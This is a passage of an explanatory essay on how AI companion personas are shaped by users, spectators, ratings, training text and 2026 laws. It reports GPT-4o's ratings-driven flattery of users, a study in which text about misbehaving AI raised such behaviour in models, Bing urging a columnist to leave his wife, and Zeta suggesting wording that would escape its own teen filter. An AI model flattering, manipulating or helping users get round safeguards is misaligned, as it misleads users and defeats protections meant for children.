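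xAI does not appear to have cited any requests for such a character. Anime girlfriends were already popular on other apps, and the company was competing for subscribers, so it had reason to expect that Ani would sell. Her jealousy resembles the possessiveness of Leo and Theodore, but Musk's remark about Valentine suggests that xAI took its ideas from the same romance fiction as everyone else. Clips of Ani spread within days, so she is a better example of a company giving spectators something to watch than of spectators influencing a company.

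Character.AI went further the following month with a social feed in its app, where people can post excerpts from their chats. Anyone who likes an excerpt can open the character with a single tap and continue the story. To go from watching a romance to having one, Ayrin had to leave Instagram, sign up for ChatGPT and write her own instructions.

There is no sign that spectators asked for the feed, and a company that earns money from advertising and subscriptions would want one anyway. Character.AI is well placed to test links 1 and 2, because it can see which excerpt a person watched before starting a chat, which character they chose and how long they stayed. If it showed some users a random selection of excerpts, it could measure whether watching a possessive boyfriend character makes people more likely to choose one.

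In November 2025, after lawsuits and questions from regulators, the company stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended chats, although they could still make stories and videos with its characters.

| Case | Visible demand | Who made it | Response | Rival causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | Return of erotic role-play | Existing users | Restored for people who had joined before February | Subscription revenue |
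| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Return of a warm model | Paying users | Restored within a day, with tone settings later | Fear of cancellations |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Keeping the model | Its remaining users | Retired | Low usage, lawsuits |
| ChatGPT erotica, 2025–26 | Erotic conversation | Users, including some who had seen others' posts | Announced, then shelved | Revenue in favour; staff, advisers and investors against |
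| Ani, July 2025 | Popularity of similar characters | Users of other apps | Launched | Competition for subscribers |
| Character.AI's feed, August 2025 | None recorded | Nobody identifiable | Launched | Advertising and time spent in the app |

### Ratings as a hidden vote

A company can also change a persona unintentionally. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company traced part of the problem to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

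In this kind of training, a reward system scores a model's answers, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' ratings. It concluded that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The update had looked good in trials with a small number of users, although some expert testers had thought it seemed slightly off.

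An invented example shows how a small change in the scoring can have a large effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and quality has the remaining weight, the total scores are:

Honest: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.9 − 0.4w

Flattering: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.7 + 0.2w

The honest answer scores higher as long as the weight w is less than one-third. At w = 0.2, it scores 0.82 and the flattering answer scores 0.74. At w = 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.78 and the honest one 0.74, so training will push the model towards flattery even though nobody's taste has changed.

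Spectators have little influence through ratings unless they also use the chatbot, because people who only watch don't rate anything. The ratings of those who do start using it are combined with everyone else's. Suppose 10% of raters came from romance videos and gave affectionate replies an average of 0.9, while the others gave them 0.5. The overall average would be 0.54, only slightly higher than the 0.5 without them. The effect could be much larger on a companion app that attracts most of its users through such videos.

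When users reward a chatbot for flattery, such as praise for their business plans, their ratings could make a general assistant easier to fall in love with, because agreeableness is part of what many people want from a partner. This could happen even if those users weren't asking for romance and nobody rated a romantic conversation.

### When transcripts become training text

When people publish conversations with AI partners, companies may collect the text from the web to train later models. By learning to predict this text, a language model may learn how an AI is supposed to talk to someone who loves it. Developers then train the model further to behave as they want, which can weaken or replace what it learned.

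*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Cameron Tice and colleagues, tested whether text about AI changes the behaviour of models trained on it. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and were trained on text with different amounts of discussion about AI behaviour. Extra documents about AI acting against people's wishes made the models more likely to do the same in tests, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of such behaviour from 45% to 9%. The effects shrank after further training but did not disappear.

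This experiment did not concern romance, and nobody appears to have published one that does. The researchers also deliberately increased the amount of relevant text, whereas posts about AI partners make up a tiny part of the web. Researchers could test the idea directly by training two copies of a model, one with the posts from Ayrin's forum and one without, and asking both to play a partner. If the first were more possessive without being told to be, the relationships people displayed on the forum would have changed the persona without anyone requesting it.

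One public transcript does seem to have affected later models. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose published the conversation, and Microsoft quickly restricted the chatbot. The following year, he found that several companies' chatbots described him negatively, and one answered a question about him with a rant. The models had probably learned this from the many articles and posts blaming Roose for what happened to Bing. Learning to criticize a particular person is very different from learning a romantic persona.

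### Guidance and limits

Users ask for warmer companions, but companies also train their models to discourage some kinds of attachment. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic allows Claude to give emotional support but asks it to help people find other sources of support as well. Neither company rules out warmth, but both object to a chatbot that makes people's other relationships seem unnecessary.

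OpenAI began introducing a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August 2026 and tries to enrol young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). Seven weeks later, the advocacy group Common Sense Media reported that some of the promised safeguards were not working (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). In October, eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

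Two American states have gone beyond reminders and crisis lines to regulate the persona itself. California's first law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. On 10 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, named after Adam Raine, which replaces the first law's provisions on minors with much stricter ones. Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

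California's *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. A chatbot may not use excessive flattery, discourage breaks or ask for purchases to keep the relationship going. Unless a parent changes the settings, children will get at most an hour per session and two hours a day, and the chatbot will not carry memories from one conversation to the next. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

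New York already required companion services to refer people at risk of suicide to a crisis centre and to remind all users every three hours that they were not talking to a human (WSHU, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a broader law in late October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the governor's office cited a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month.

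The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) is worded very broadly. For minors, it prohibits output suggesting that a chatbot is "a real or fictional individual or character that is human". Theodore, the 38-year-old woodworker, would break this rule even if he never said anything sexual. On a literal reading, so would a chatbot playing Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson. The law also bans all flattery, while California's bans only flattery that is out of proportion.

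A policy analyst quoted by Levy asked where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The Business Council of New York State argued that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The attorney general can write more detailed rules, which may settle some of these doubts.

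Both laws can also affect adults. New York's restrictions apply to everyone whose age the company has not checked, so an adult who refuses an age check would lose her AI boyfriend. In California, a company can avoid checking ages if it applies most of the children's protections to all its users. A small company might prefer to remove romance altogether.

Both laws restrict what a chatbot may say to a 15-year-old, but neither stops her from watching Sarah and Sinclair. They therefore affect links 3 and 4 of the feedback claim but not link 1. Another California law signed the same day might reduce how much she watches, because it requires social media companies either to remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms.

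China's rules cover more adults. Since 15 July 2026, services offering "sustained emotional interaction" have had to issue reminders after two hours of continuous use and show pop-up warnings to users with signs of dependency (Xinhua, *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots*, 2026). Companies must also carry out safety assessments and give elderly users extra protection (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The rules ban AI romantic partners and virtual relatives for minors (Sixth Tone, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, 2026).

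*China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew their companion features before the deadline. The rules did not require companies to close these features to adults, and demand from people like Chen was easy to see. But Doubao and Qwen are general assistants, so their owners may have decided that companions were not worth the trouble.

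South Korea, where SBS had just finished showing celebrities on dates with avatars, is still working on its rules. In October 2026, a member of parliament presented figures showing that people spent about 110 million hours a month on Zeta, a character chatbot made by Scatter Lab. That was more than twice the figure for ChatGPT, and nearly nine in ten Zeta users were in their teens or twenties, according to Choi and Jang (2026) in the newspaper Financial News.

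Another lawmaker's office tested Zeta's "safe mode" for teenagers. The filter blocked about 200 messages, but repeated attempts to get round it produced scenes of sexual violence involving underage characters. In some cases, the chatbot suggested wording that would escape the filter, so teenagers may not need to learn jailbreaks from one another.

Scatter Lab plans to limit users aged 19 and under to three hours a day by default and to 100,000 won a month, and its rival Wrtn has announced similar limits for 2027. The head of South Korea's media regulator agreed in principle that teenagers needed protection from overuse. He promised to work on changes to the law on information networks and to the AI Basic Act, the general AI law that took effect in January 2026. These proposals cover time, money and harmful content, but they would still allow a chatbot to profess love to a 16-year-old.

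### Should companies give people the persona they want?

The main case for giving users the persona they want is respect for adults who have chosen a harmless pleasure. Companions make some people happier, and in experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Taking a persona away can hurt users, as it did on Replika, and can drive them to jailbreaks or to apps with weaker safeguards. A company that overrides its users also imposes its own idea of a good relationship on them, often to avoid embarrassment.

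Those who want companies to resist users' wishes reply that people often reward things they would not choose on reflection. OpenAI's users gave high ratings to a model that many of them disliked once they noticed its flattery. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The participants decided how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use, but a company that earns money from long conversations has little reason to find out whether it did. Just Security argues that American lawmakers should treat emotional dependency as a risk at every age, as China has begun to do, rather than mainly as a danger to children.

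The right response depends largely on which part of the persona people want. A friendlier tone is easy to try and to switch off, so there is little reason to refuse it to adults. A companion that discourages breaks, or asks for money to keep the relationship going, makes it harder for users to change their minds. California bans both practices for children. Extending those bans to adults would deprive users of very little, because hardly anyone asks for a companion that charges them to continue the relationship.

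Companies could also change personas less abruptly. GPT-4o's users had no warning in August 2025 and 15 days' notice in 2026, which is little time to say goodbye to a partner of two years or to move a half-written novel elsewhere.

Requests from spectators deserve more caution than requests from experienced users. Spectators have seen only the scenes that other people chose to post, so they know less about living with a jealous companion than someone who has done it for a year. The 21-year-old whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed did not enjoy the possessive character she ended up with. A company could let newcomers try such a persona for a week, then ask whether they want to keep it.
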